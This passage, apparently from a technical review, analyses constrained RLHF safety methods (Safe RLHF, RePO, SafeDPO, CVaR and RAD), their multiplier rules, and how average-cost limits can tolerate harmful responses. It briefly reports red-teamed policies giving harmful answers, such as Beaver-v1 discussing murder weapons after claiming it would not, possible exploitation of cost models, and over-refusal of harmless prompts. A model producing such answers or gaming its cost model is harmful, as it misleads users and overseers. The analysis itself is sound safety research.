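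| Update | $\lambda$ when 2 points above the limit | Change | $\lambda$ when 2 points below the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 1.083 | +0.083 | 0.923 | −0.077 |
| 2 | 1.181 | +0.098 | 0.857 | −0.066 |
| 3 | 1.298 | +0.117 | 0.801 | −0.057 |
| 11 | 5.44 | | 0.52 | |

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises faster and faster while the policy exceeds the limit, and falls more and more slowly once the policy is within it. For small steps, each update lowers $1/\lambda$ by about $\alpha$ times the excess. Under this approximation, a constant excess of 2 would bring $1/\lambda$ from 1 to zero in about 12 updates. The exact updates take $\lambda$ past 60 on the fourteenth update and past 8,000 on the fifteenth. In real training, the policy should become safer long before then, which shrinks the excess.

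$\lambda$ falls much more gradually. After 100 updates at 2 points below the limit, it is still about 0.11. If the policy then exceeded the limit by 2 points, $\lambda$ would need about 100 more updates to return to 1. A long stretch below the limit therefore slows the response to a later breach. This could matter in practice because the training curve Dai and colleagues show for their first round covers only about 300 steps.

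The more common rule is additive. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives it as $\lambda_{k+1} = \max(\lambda_k + \eta \times \text{excess},\, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.04$ and an excess of 2, $\lambda$ rises by 0.08 at each update, whatever its current value. At 2 points below the limit, it falls from 1 to exactly zero in 13 updates, and it can rise again just as fast. The additive rule recovers sooner after a long safe stretch than the logarithmic rule does, but it raises an already high multiplier far more slowly.

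Both rules respond to an average over past responses rather than the policy's current cost, so $\lambda$ can keep rising after the policy has become safe. If the cost drops suddenly from 2 points above the limit to 2 points below, the moving average doesn't reach the limit until the new responses fill half of its window. This delay is one cause of the overshooting that OmniSafe lists among the method's problems.

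The same guide warns that results are sensitive to the starting value and the step size, because large values can sacrifice reward and small ones can fail to enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to models that take images as well as text, found the final policy insensitive to the starting value. Both can be right, because the influence of the starting value fades only if training lasts long enough for the accumulated excess to move $1/\lambda$ well away from it.

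### Settings in the three rounds

Dai and colleagues changed several settings and the mix of training prompts from round to round. From the second round on, researchers added red-teaming prompts, which are attacks that had succeeded.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost limit $\tau$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
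| Weight on Alpaca's example answers | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |

The limit of −3 is a safety margin. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe the constant $d = -\tau$ as a setting "to overshoot the constraint". A policy with a mean cost of −1 would meet a limit of 0, so $\lambda$ would fall, but it is 2 points over a limit of −3, so $\lambda$ rises. On the cost model's scale, a labeler has about a 5% chance of marking a response with a cost of −3 as "harmful".

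The stricter threshold did not necessarily make the constraint harder to meet. Unsolved safety prompts fell from 66% of the training prompts in the first round to 17% in the third, when red-teaming prompts made up another 11%. Because the limit applies to the average over all prompts, a larger share of solved prompts allows higher costs on the others.

### What a cap does

The rule lets $\lambda$ grow without bound, but some implementations cap it. One run script, which a third party uploaded to Hugging Face, sets a maximum of 5. It carries the copyright notice of PKU-Alignment, the team behind Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF paper's tables of settings list no maximum, and the script also uses a different step size (0.1) and $\beta$ (0.01). So although the script is good evidence that people run the code with a cap, it only weakly suggests that the published policies were trained with one.

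With the multiplier capped at 5, one point of cost never counts for more than five points of reward. In the earlier example of a refusal with reward 1 and cost −1 and a harmful answer with cost 3, the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal once its reward exceeds 21. Smaller differences in cost take less reward to offset. Dai and colleagues plot rewards on a scale of roughly −4 to 4. If training rewards stayed in that range, the largest possible gain would be 8 points, enough to offset an increase of 1.6 points in cost at the cap. That increase could take a response from −0.8, on the safe side of zero, to +0.8, on the harmful side.

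A cap also changes the constrained problem itself. Without one, the worst-case $\lambda$ for a policy that breaks the limit is infinite, which is why the Lagrangian contains a hard limit on the mean cost in theory. With a maximum of 5, the worst case is only

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 5} \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big) \;=\; 5\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

A policy whose mean cost is 1 point over the limit loses five points of mean reward, so a gain of six points more than offsets the penalty. A large enough gain in reward can therefore now outweigh a breach of even the average-cost limit. If the best policy at $\lambda = 5$ still breaks the limit, the multiplier stays at 5 and the breach continues. The right-hand side is also a fixed penalty on the excess, the same form that Pandit and colleagues propose to replace the multiplier.

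Developers cap the multiplier because an uncapped one can ruin a training run. Ji and colleagues found that plain updates could make their image-and-text models collapse, so they set a maximum for $\lambda$. During training, $\lambda$ quickly reached that maximum, stayed there for a while, oscillated, and then fell to zero. The published Safe RLHF rule has a similar weakness when $\lambda$ is high. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, a single update when the cost is 2 points below the limit subtracts 8 from $\ln\lambda$, which cuts $\lambda$ to about 0.03. If the policy then exceeded the limit by 2 points at every update, $\lambda$ would take about 360 updates to return to 1. With $\lambda$ capped at 5, the same update would lower it only to 3.4.

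Liu and colleagues likewise clip the multiplier to a fixed range in their test on Safe RLHF data. Their convergence proof relies on the multiplier being bounded, so it covers the problem with a finite penalty weight, not the one with a hard limit on harm.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, and each of its three rounds ended with a run of PPO-Lagrangian. The resulting policies are Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

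On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that humans judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. The policy also became more helpful, so the drop did not come merely from refusing everything. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness with Elo scores, a rating system from chess that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into points.

| Elo gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
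|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human figures mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness. These are large gains for a 7-billion-parameter model. Labeling for the experiment cost about $70,000, and training equipment cost about $120,000.

The result is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole but much weaker evidence about the multiplier, because each round also brought new labels, new reward and cost models, red-team prompts and different settings. Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference model, so the KL penalty in the third round measured the distance from Beaver-v2 and did not directly limit the total distance from Alpaca-7B. A fixed weight might have done as well with three rounds of fresh data. Testing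 that would have required rerunning all three rounds with a fixed weight and labeling each new policy's responses.

Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling help and harm separately. They had crowdworkers give a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses, then trained a policy on those preferences with ordinary PPO. The policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. Separate labels therefore seem to matter, at least when combined with a weight that can use them.

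Dai and colleagues also selected which policy to keep. To avoid over-optimization, they evaluated several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in a run) using the unified reward and cost models and human judgments on a small test set. They did this for every method they compared, which kept the selection fair. But the published safety figures therefore reflect this human screening as well as the effect of the multiplier.

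### Seven fixed weights

In the most direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a constant $\nu$ and trained policies on the score $r - \nu c$ for seven values of $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced policies, but these still did worse than Safe RLHF.

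At any moment, PPO-Lagrangian is also optimizing a weighted score. If $\lambda$ settled at 1.5, training with a fixed weight of 1.5 would pursue the same trade-off between reward and cost. Adjusting the multiplier can still help by finding a suitable weight without a search, and by penalizing harm heavily early on, while the policy is often harmful, and less later. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. A developer who only needed the right weight could have tried a few more values between 1 and 5.

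A weak KL penalty, rather than the constant weight, may also explain part of the "over-optimization" in these runs. The formula $r - \nu c$ does not divide by $1+\nu$. If the runs used the ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, then at $\nu = 100$ the penalty was about fifty times weaker, relative to the combined score, than in Safe RLHF with the KL term split in half. The policies with high weights would then have been much freer to drift toward whatever the cost model scored lowest.

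The judge's instructions may also have favored balanced policies. When grading harmlessness, GPT-4 was to give higher scores to a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information". Safe responses also had to try to bring "more helpful information". A policy trained at $\nu = 100$ that refuses briefly could therefore lose points for harmlessness even though its refusals are safe.

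Later experiments also favor adjusting the weight. Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2-VL-7B, an image-and-text model. With fixed weights, the results varied strongly with the weight, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adjusted multiplier, win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed near 70% whatever the starting value. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, includes a case where an adjusted multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the required constraint level, while the nearest fixed penalty that met the constraint reached 74%. The paper also points out that finding a good fixed weight takes many runs, even though each run appears to need less compute.

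Pandit and colleagues conclude the opposite. Human evaluators preferred their CS-RLHF policy, trained with a fixed weight, in about 60% of comparisons. But they also replaced the cost model, so either change could explain the preference. Overall, the evidence supports the multiplier as a practical way to find a good trade-off with less searching than fixed weights require. None of these comparisons tests whether the multiplier can hold a limit when the reward for breaking it is very high.

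### The remaining 2.45%

A single harmful response breaches a per-response limit, and Beaver-v3 gave one on about one in 41 evaluation prompts. If each response had an independent 2.45% chance of being harmful, a user would have an even chance of seeing at least one in 28 attempts. The rate on everyday questions is probably lower, since many of the evaluation prompts were designed to provoke harm. A determined attacker could get a rate higher than 2.45% by choosing prompts that work.

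Beaver-v3's 2.45% share of harmful responses is compatible with the average-cost limit of −3. Suppose harmful responses cost +6 and safe ones −6. The mean cost would then be −5.7, far below the limit, and the limit would still be met if 25% of responses were harmful. Even if the cost model were perfect and Beaver-v3 met its limit, the limit would not explain why the harmful share was as low as 2.45%. That share depended on the costs the policy reached and on the people who selected the checkpoint.

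The evaluation may also miss rare failures. Dai and colleagues plotted costs and rewards for the four models using responses generated by greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one response per prompt. A per-response limit must also cover the less likely responses that users would get when the policy samples at random, but the 2.45% does not account for them if the human labels cover only the greedy responses.

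Such failures appeared in red-teaming. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer, then discussed knives and firearms anyway. Beaver-v2 readily explained the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v3 refused both requests, but the training data by then included successful attacks, so its refusals don't show how it would handle new ones.

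## What a limit on average cost permits

Dai and colleagues started with a limit on the cost of each response. That limit is much harder to train for, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead.

Reinforcement learning works with averages over samples. A batch of 64 responses gives a usable estimate of the mean cost and how it changes with the policy's parameters. But it can't be used to show that the responses outside the batch are safe, because there are about $10^{450}$ possible 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A limit on the mean also has the same form as the reward objective, so the same training method can handle both.

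Dai and colleagues introduced the constant $d = -\tau$ to control the probability of harmful responses. A limit on the mean cost controls that probability only if the costs of safe and harmful responses stay fixed, but training changes them.

### How much harm fits under the limit

Suppose that every safe response costs −5, every harmful one costs +10, and a share $p$ of responses is harmful. The mean cost is then $10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$. A limit of 0 allows $p$ to reach one third, and a limit of −3 allows 13%. More generally, if safe responses cost $-s$ and harmful ones $+h$, the limit allows any share up to

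$$p_{\max} = \frac{s + \tau}{s + h}$$

| Cost of safe responses | Cost of harmful responses | Harmful share allowed at $\tau = 0$ | Harmful share allowed at $\tau = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +10 | 33% | 13% |
| −5 | +2 | 71% | 29% |
| −12 | +10 | 55% | 41% |

The last row is the most troubling, because it differs from the first only in the lower cost of its safe responses. A policy might learn to refuse with longer and more emphatic warnings, which add little for users. If the cost model then lowers the cost of these refusals from −5 to −12, a limit of −3 allows the policy to give harmful answers three times as often.

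A developer could try to choose $\tau$ to match a target share of harmful responses. If safe responses have a cost of −5 and harmful ones +10, a limit of −4.85 allows up to 1% of responses to be harmful. But if the cost of safe responses later drifts to −12, the same limit allows up to 33%. To keep the share at 1%, the developer would have to keep measuring both costs and adjusting $\tau$, so it would be simpler to limit the share directly.

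### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a policy answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful.

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian score of a response, $r - \lambda c$, doesn't depend on how the policy answers other prompts. But $\lambda$ itself depends on the mean cost across prompts. When refusals become safer, the mean cost falls below the threshold, $\lambda$ falls too, and harmful answers are penalized less on every prompt.

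To test whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues picked three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near or below zero. On the third set, the model already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. They ran each training method five times with different random seeds. Safe RLHF made the model no safer on the third set. By the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still harmful, compared with only a few responses per batch under the method Peng and colleagues propose.

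Finished models can also meet a limit on mean cost while giving some responses that the cost model scores as unsafe. Peng and colleagues tested two policies trained with Safe RLHF and a limit of 0: Beaver-v1 and a policy they trained themselves from the smaller, newer Llama3.2-3B. On test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset, the mean costs were −12.5 and −6.9, far below the limit, but the cost model scored only 90.6% and 76.7% of the responses as safe.

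These figures imply that the safe responses alone had mean costs of −13.8 or lower for Beaver-v1 and −9.0 or lower for the Llama policy. If the harmful responses cost +10 on average, a limit of 0 would have allowed about 60% of Beaver-v1's responses and 55% of the Llama policy's to be harmful. As with Beaver-v3, something other than the limit kept the actual harmful shares lower. For the Llama policy, this was probably in part because Peng and colleagues didn't let $\lambda$ fall below 1, so training kept penalizing cost long after the policy had met the limit.

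### Removing the credit for safe responses

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost in the penalty with the rectified cost, $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$. This is zero for every safe response, so a response with a cost of −10 can no longer offset one with a cost of +5.

Rectification also changes which safe responses training favors. The table gives the scores of three invented responses at $\lambda = 2$.

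| Response | Reward | Cost | $r - 2c$ | $r - 2c^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic refusal | 1 | −6 | 13 | 1 |
| Careful, useful answer | 3 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful answer | 4 | +3 | −2 | −2 |

The emphatic refusal scores highest under the plain cost because it gets 12 points for being safer than it needs to be. Rectifying the cost removes those points, so the useful answer scores highest, but the refusal's lead over the harmful answer also shrinks from 15 points to 3. At the same weight, a helpful but harmful answer can then outscore a refusal more easily, so the rectified penalty needs a larger weight.

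RePO supplies one by never lowering $\lambda$. After each batch it applies the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\big(\lambda_t + \alpha\,\overline{c^+_t},\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where $\overline{c^+_t}$ is the mean rectified cost of the batch. This number can't be negative, so $\lambda$ rises after any batch that contains a harmful response and otherwise stays where it is. A long safe stretch therefore doesn't lower the penalty for the next harmful answer, as it does in Safe RLHF.

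Pandit and colleagues rectify the average cost instead of each response's cost, so low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones. Their stated reason for this choice is that enforcing safety for each sample would make optimization "brittle".

### The equivalence theorem

Peng and colleagues prove that the problem with a per-response limit of zero is equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[c^+]$$

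The rectified cost is never negative, so its mean is zero only if harmful responses have zero probability. For a policy that never gives a harmful response, the last term is zero at every $\lambda$, which leaves the ordinary objective. For any other policy, the mean rectified cost is positive, and the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity. So the best policy never gives a harmful response, provided that such a policy exists.

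The theorem shows that the per-response limit is a hard limit as long as $\lambda$ can be infinite, just as the average-cost limit is in the ordinary Lagrangian. The proof would also work with any other measure that is zero for safe responses and positive for harmful ones, such as the harmful share, so it gives no particular reason to prefer the rectified cost. It also doesn't show how well a finite $\lambda$ works.

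In theory, a finite multiplier may be enough to enforce a limit on average cost. The usual guarantee requires Slater's condition, which holds if some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. The rectified constraint fails this condition because no policy can have a mean rectified cost below zero. Peng and colleagues accept that strict constraints probably rule out the usual guarantee. They describe their $\lambda$ as a penalty that never decreases, not as a Lagrange multiplier.

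### What the cap changes

In practice, RePO caps the penalty weight $\lambda$ because Peng and colleagues found that it could grow too fast to control. They set the cap at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. As in Safe RLHF, the cap replaces the infinite worst case with a finite penalty, $\lambda_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[c^+]$, which a large enough gain in reward can offset.

For Alpaca-7B, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 times the mean rectified cost of each batch. The untrained model's mean cost on the test prompts is 6.24, and its mean rectified cost must be at least as high. If training batches resembled the test prompts and the policy didn't improve, $\lambda$ would reach its cap of 15 within 23 updates. Improvement in the policy delays this, but once $\lambda$ reaches the cap it stays there, and RePO then trains with a fixed weight.

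A result by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, helps to show how much protection a finite weight can still give. They consider a flat charge $C$ on every response with a cost above zero. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the reference model answers each prompt safely with probability at least $\delta$. The best policy then gives a harmful response to any prompt with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if

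$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a reward range of 8 points, $\delta = 1\%$ and the KL strength that Peng and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.05$, a charge of 8.5 keeps the harmful share at or below 1%, and a charge of 8.9 keeps it below one in a million. In both cases, 8 points of the charge cover the range of rewards. The share reaches zero only as the charge goes to infinity.

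RePO's penalty is $\lambda$ times the cost. At the cap of 15, a response with a cost of 1 loses 15 points, which is more than enough to outweigh any gain in reward, but a response with a cost of 0.1 loses only 1.5. The bound covers only responses with costs above about 0.57 at a cap of 15, or 0.11 at a cap of 80. Responses just over the harm threshold can still gain more reward than they lose to the penalty. This would be tolerable if the cost model were accurate, but a dangerous answer that it mistakenly scores at +0.1 gets the same small penalty.

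These figures describe the objective in the theorem, but the training step differs from it. Peng and colleagues divide the update for each harmful response by $1+\lambda$, as Safe RLHF does for all responses. At $\lambda = 15$, the cost already has 15/16 of the weight in that update, so raising $\lambda$ to 80, or even to infinity, would barely change it. They also multiply the reward's contribution by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and 0.05 for Llama3.2-3B. Since this makes each point of cost count 10 or 20 times as much relative to a point of reward, these settings may matter more than the cap.

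The second departure is in how RePO rectifies. A response with a negative cost advantage was less harmful than predicted but may still be unsafe, so Peng and colleagues split each batch into safe and harmful responses. They update on reward alone for the safe responses, and on reward and cost together for the harmful ones.

Comparing an answer's cost with the critic's prediction works well when the policy already refuses most of the time. The critic then predicts a low cost, so a rare harmful answer has a large cost advantage and the update strongly discourages it. But suppose the policy usually answers a prompt harmfully, and the critic predicts a cost of +8. A harmful answer at +3 has a lower cost than predicted, so the cost part of the update makes it more likely. A refusal gets no credit for its safety and may become less likely if it is less helpful than predicted. On cost, the exact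 rectified objective would favor the refusal over a harmful answer at either +3 or +8. RePO may therefore depend on starting from a model that refuses reasonably often.

### Results for RePO

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains on preference pairs for one goal and then for the other. They evaluated the models with the same cost model they had trained against, so they added GPT-4o as a second judge.

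| | Mean cost | Safe rate (cost model) | Change in mean reward | Safe rate (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 | 59.5% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca data | 7.51 | 41.6% | | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
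| with SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 | 25.0% |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

The Alpaca-7B policies trained with Safe RLHF and RePO differ by only 1.35 points in mean cost, but the harmful share is 9.4% with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. RePO also raised the mean reward while Safe RLHF lowered it, as one would expect if training with RePO stopped encouraging increasingly emphatic refusals.

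The two safe-rate columns come from different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the test prompts of Safe RLHF's dataset. GPT-4o judged 518 prompts, of which only 100 came from that dataset. The others came from a collection by Bianchi and colleagues that covers hate speech, malicious instructions, controversial topics and physical safety. On the 100 shared-source prompts the judges agree much better:

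| Safe rate on prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset | Cost model, full test set | GPT-4o, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 48% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 81% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | 96.1% | 94% |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 73% |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | 91.5% | 86% |

Most of the gap between 91% and 51% for Safe RLHF therefore comes from the prompts rather than a stricter judge. The remaining 10 points could reflect some exploitation of the cost model, but a sample of 100 is too small to be sure. The hardest prompts were requests for bad advice about physical safety, such as a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. For both starting models, GPT-4o rated only 49% of RePO's responses to these prompts as safe, compared with 22% and 24% for Safe RLHF.

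Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but other settings differ too. The Alpaca-7B baseline was Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues trained with a stronger KL penalty and for three passes over the prompts instead of one. For Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times the baseline's, and Peng and colleagues list a reduced weight on reward only for RePO. A lower weight on reward would make almost any penalty method safer. The results are therefore good evidence for RePO as a whole, but weaker evidence that rectification caused the improvement.

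RePO doesn't meet the per-response limit in its theorem either. About one in 26 responses from the Alpaca-7B policy and about one in 12 from the Llama3.2-3B policy were still harmful according to the cost model.

### Training without a penalty weight

SafeDPO uses a different method to apply the limit to each response. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Before training, Kim and colleagues swap the order of any pair in which the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, so that the safe one counts as preferred. They discard pairs in which both responses are harmful. This enforces a hard limit at least in the training data, where a harmful response is never preferred, however helpful it is.

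They prove that the best policy under this objective gives harmful responses zero probability. The trained policies came close by some measures. On the test prompts of Safe RLHF's dataset, GPT-4 rated all of the responses safe and a cost model rated about 97% safe. Five human annotators, who judged two responses to each of 100 of these prompts, rated safety lower, at 0.943 out of 1 for SafeDPO, close to the 0.932 for Safe RLHF. Helpfulness was also nearly equal, at 0.499 for SafeDPO and 0.497 for Safe RLHF.

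The policies differed more on XSTest. GPT-5.1 rated all of SafeDPO's responses to the 200 harmful prompts safe, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. But SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict limit. When harmful responses must have zero probability, a policy that can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones has to refuse both.

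### Limiting the worst responses

Between the mean and the single worst response lies a third option: limiting the average of the worst few percent. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that a share $q$ of responses costs at most $Q(q)$. For the worst share $a$ of responses,

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \frac{1}{a}\int_{1-a}^{1} Q(q)\, dq$$

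With $a = 100\%$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $a$ shrinks toward zero it approaches the cost of the worst response.

Unlike a limit on the mean, a CVaR limit of zero on the worst 10% of responses keeps the harmful share below 10%, however low the costs of the safe responses are. If 10% or more of the responses had costs above zero, the worst 10% would all be harmful and their average cost would exceed the limit. Safe responses can still offset harmful ones, but only within the worst 10%. In the example with costs of −5 and +10, the CVaR limit allows 3.3% of responses to be harmful, while a limit of zero on the mean allows one third.

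Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much the two kinds of limit differ in simulated robots. The cost is the number of safety violations in an episode, and the budget is 25. In their example, a policy has no violations in 90 episodes and 100 violations in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. A multiplier can't react to this because its update depends only on the mean.

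In their tests, constrained policy optimization met the budget on a navigation task with a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, or 5.6 times the budget. They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the same task, including multipliers adjusted according to the worst episodes. With all four, the robots nearly stopped doing the task, and the worst tenth still averaged about 130 or more. On two tasks that involved running below a speed limit, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget without losing much reward.

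Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. The robots' tasks differ too much from conversation for the numbers to apply, but the explanation is relevant because a language model can nearly always respond safely by refusing. Refusing a dangerous request may earn little reward, so a tail limit could be easy to meet and still make the model less helpful.

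Researchers also use CVaR to protect helpfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximizes the average reward of the worst responses rather than of all responses. This makes very poor responses rarer, but it limits harm only if the reward model penalizes harm.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraining the whole distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile.

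RAD doesn't impose this condition directly. It maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, subject to

$$I = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The subscript + again replaces negative values with zero. $I$ adds up the improvements over the reference model, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement required. The function $w$ sets how much each quantile counts. Equal weights treat all responses alike, while a weight of 10 on the worst tenth and zero elsewhere counts only the responses that CVaR measures. A multiplier enforces the constraint by rising while $I$ is below $\kappa$ and falling while it is above.

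The formula leaves out any quantile at which the policy has become more harmful than the reference model. Let $D$ be the weighted sum of these deteriorations, which Chittepu and colleagues call reverse violations. With equal weights, the change in the mean cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c] - I + D$$

and with the tail weights the same equation holds for CVaR. RAD requires a large $I$ but puts no limit on $D$. The guarantee of an improvement by $\kappa$ therefore holds only if $D$ is zero, as Chittepu and colleagues state in their corollary.

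An invented example shows what can go wrong at $\kappa = 10$ with equal weights:

| | Best 90% of responses | Worst 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2 | +18 | 0 |
| New policy | −14 | +40 | −8.6 |

The best 90% improve by 12 points each, so $I = 10.8$ and the new policy passes, even though the worst 10% become much more harmful, with $D = 2.2$. Safe RLHF with the matching threshold of −10 would reject this policy, because its mean cost of −8.6 is above the threshold.

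With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than the average-cost limit it replaces. Any policy whose mean cost is at least $\kappa$ below the reference model's has $I \ge \kappa$, because $D$ can't be negative, but a policy with $I \ge \kappa$ doesn't necessarily lower the mean cost by $\kappa$.

Tail weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose half of the worst tenth falls from +18 to −6 and the other half rises to +48. The improvement is 12, which satisfies the constraint, even though the average of the worst tenth has risen from 18 to 21. Constraining $I - D$ instead of $I$ would prevent this, because it limits CVaR itself.

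Training may still avoid such outcomes. Chittepu and colleagues say that reverse violations typically approach zero near convergence, and making harmful responses rarer does raise $I$. But wherever the policy is already worse than the reference model, a small reduction in cost leaves $I$ unchanged. In the first example, the constraint gives almost no incentive to bring the worst responses down from +40 to +30. The algorithm uses a slightly smoothed version of $I$, so this holds only approximately. The main comparisons report $I - D$ as a single number, so they don't show how large $D$ was.

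The constraint only requires improvement relative to the reference model. If the costliest tenth of the reference model's responses has an average cost of +30, a policy whose costliest tenth averages +20 satisfies $\kappa = 10$, even though all the responses in that tenth may be harmful.

### RAD in practice

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using RAD with several choices of $w$ and using Safe RLHF, with three random seeds for each. They set $\kappa = 10$ for RAD and $\tau = -10$ for Safe RLHF. These settings are comparable because the reference model's mean cost was close to zero. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

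| Method | Safe rate (cost model) | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: less harmful / tie / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% (±5) | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% (±10) | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising as $q^2$ | 96% (±1) | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |

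With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected given the looser constraint. Targeting only the 90th percentile gave unstable results and a lower safe rate. The variants that emphasized the worst responses scored better on the cost model. On HarmBench, the CVaR variant led by under 4 points, which is less than the variation between seeds. The variant with weights rising as $q^2$ led more clearly, by almost 10 points.

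The safe rates depend on where the cost model puts zero. Chittepu and colleagues say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safe and harmful labels to fix the zero point, but they also describe the loss as the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point undetermined. If they used rankings alone, the 97% safe rate isn't the share of responses that a labeler would call safe, though the order of the methods may still be informative.

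The CVaR variant gives the clearest evidence that a lower mean cost doesn't imply fewer harmful responses. It reduced the mean cost from the starting model's level by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, yet the cost model scored only 3% of its responses as harmful, compared with 7% of Safe RLHF's. The reward model also scored its responses below Safe RLHF's more often than above them, so the variant gave up some helpfulness.

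## The best policy at a given weight

The policy and $\lambda$ both change during training, so it is hard to tell how much protection a particular weight provides. For a fixed $\lambda$, though, the KL-penalized problem has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how often the best possible policy would still give a harmful response. The solution assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Real networks and training runs fall short of that, so the trained policy may differ from the optimal one.

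### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt $x$. The policy should maximize its average weighted score, $r - \lambda c$, minus the KL penalty. To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescale:

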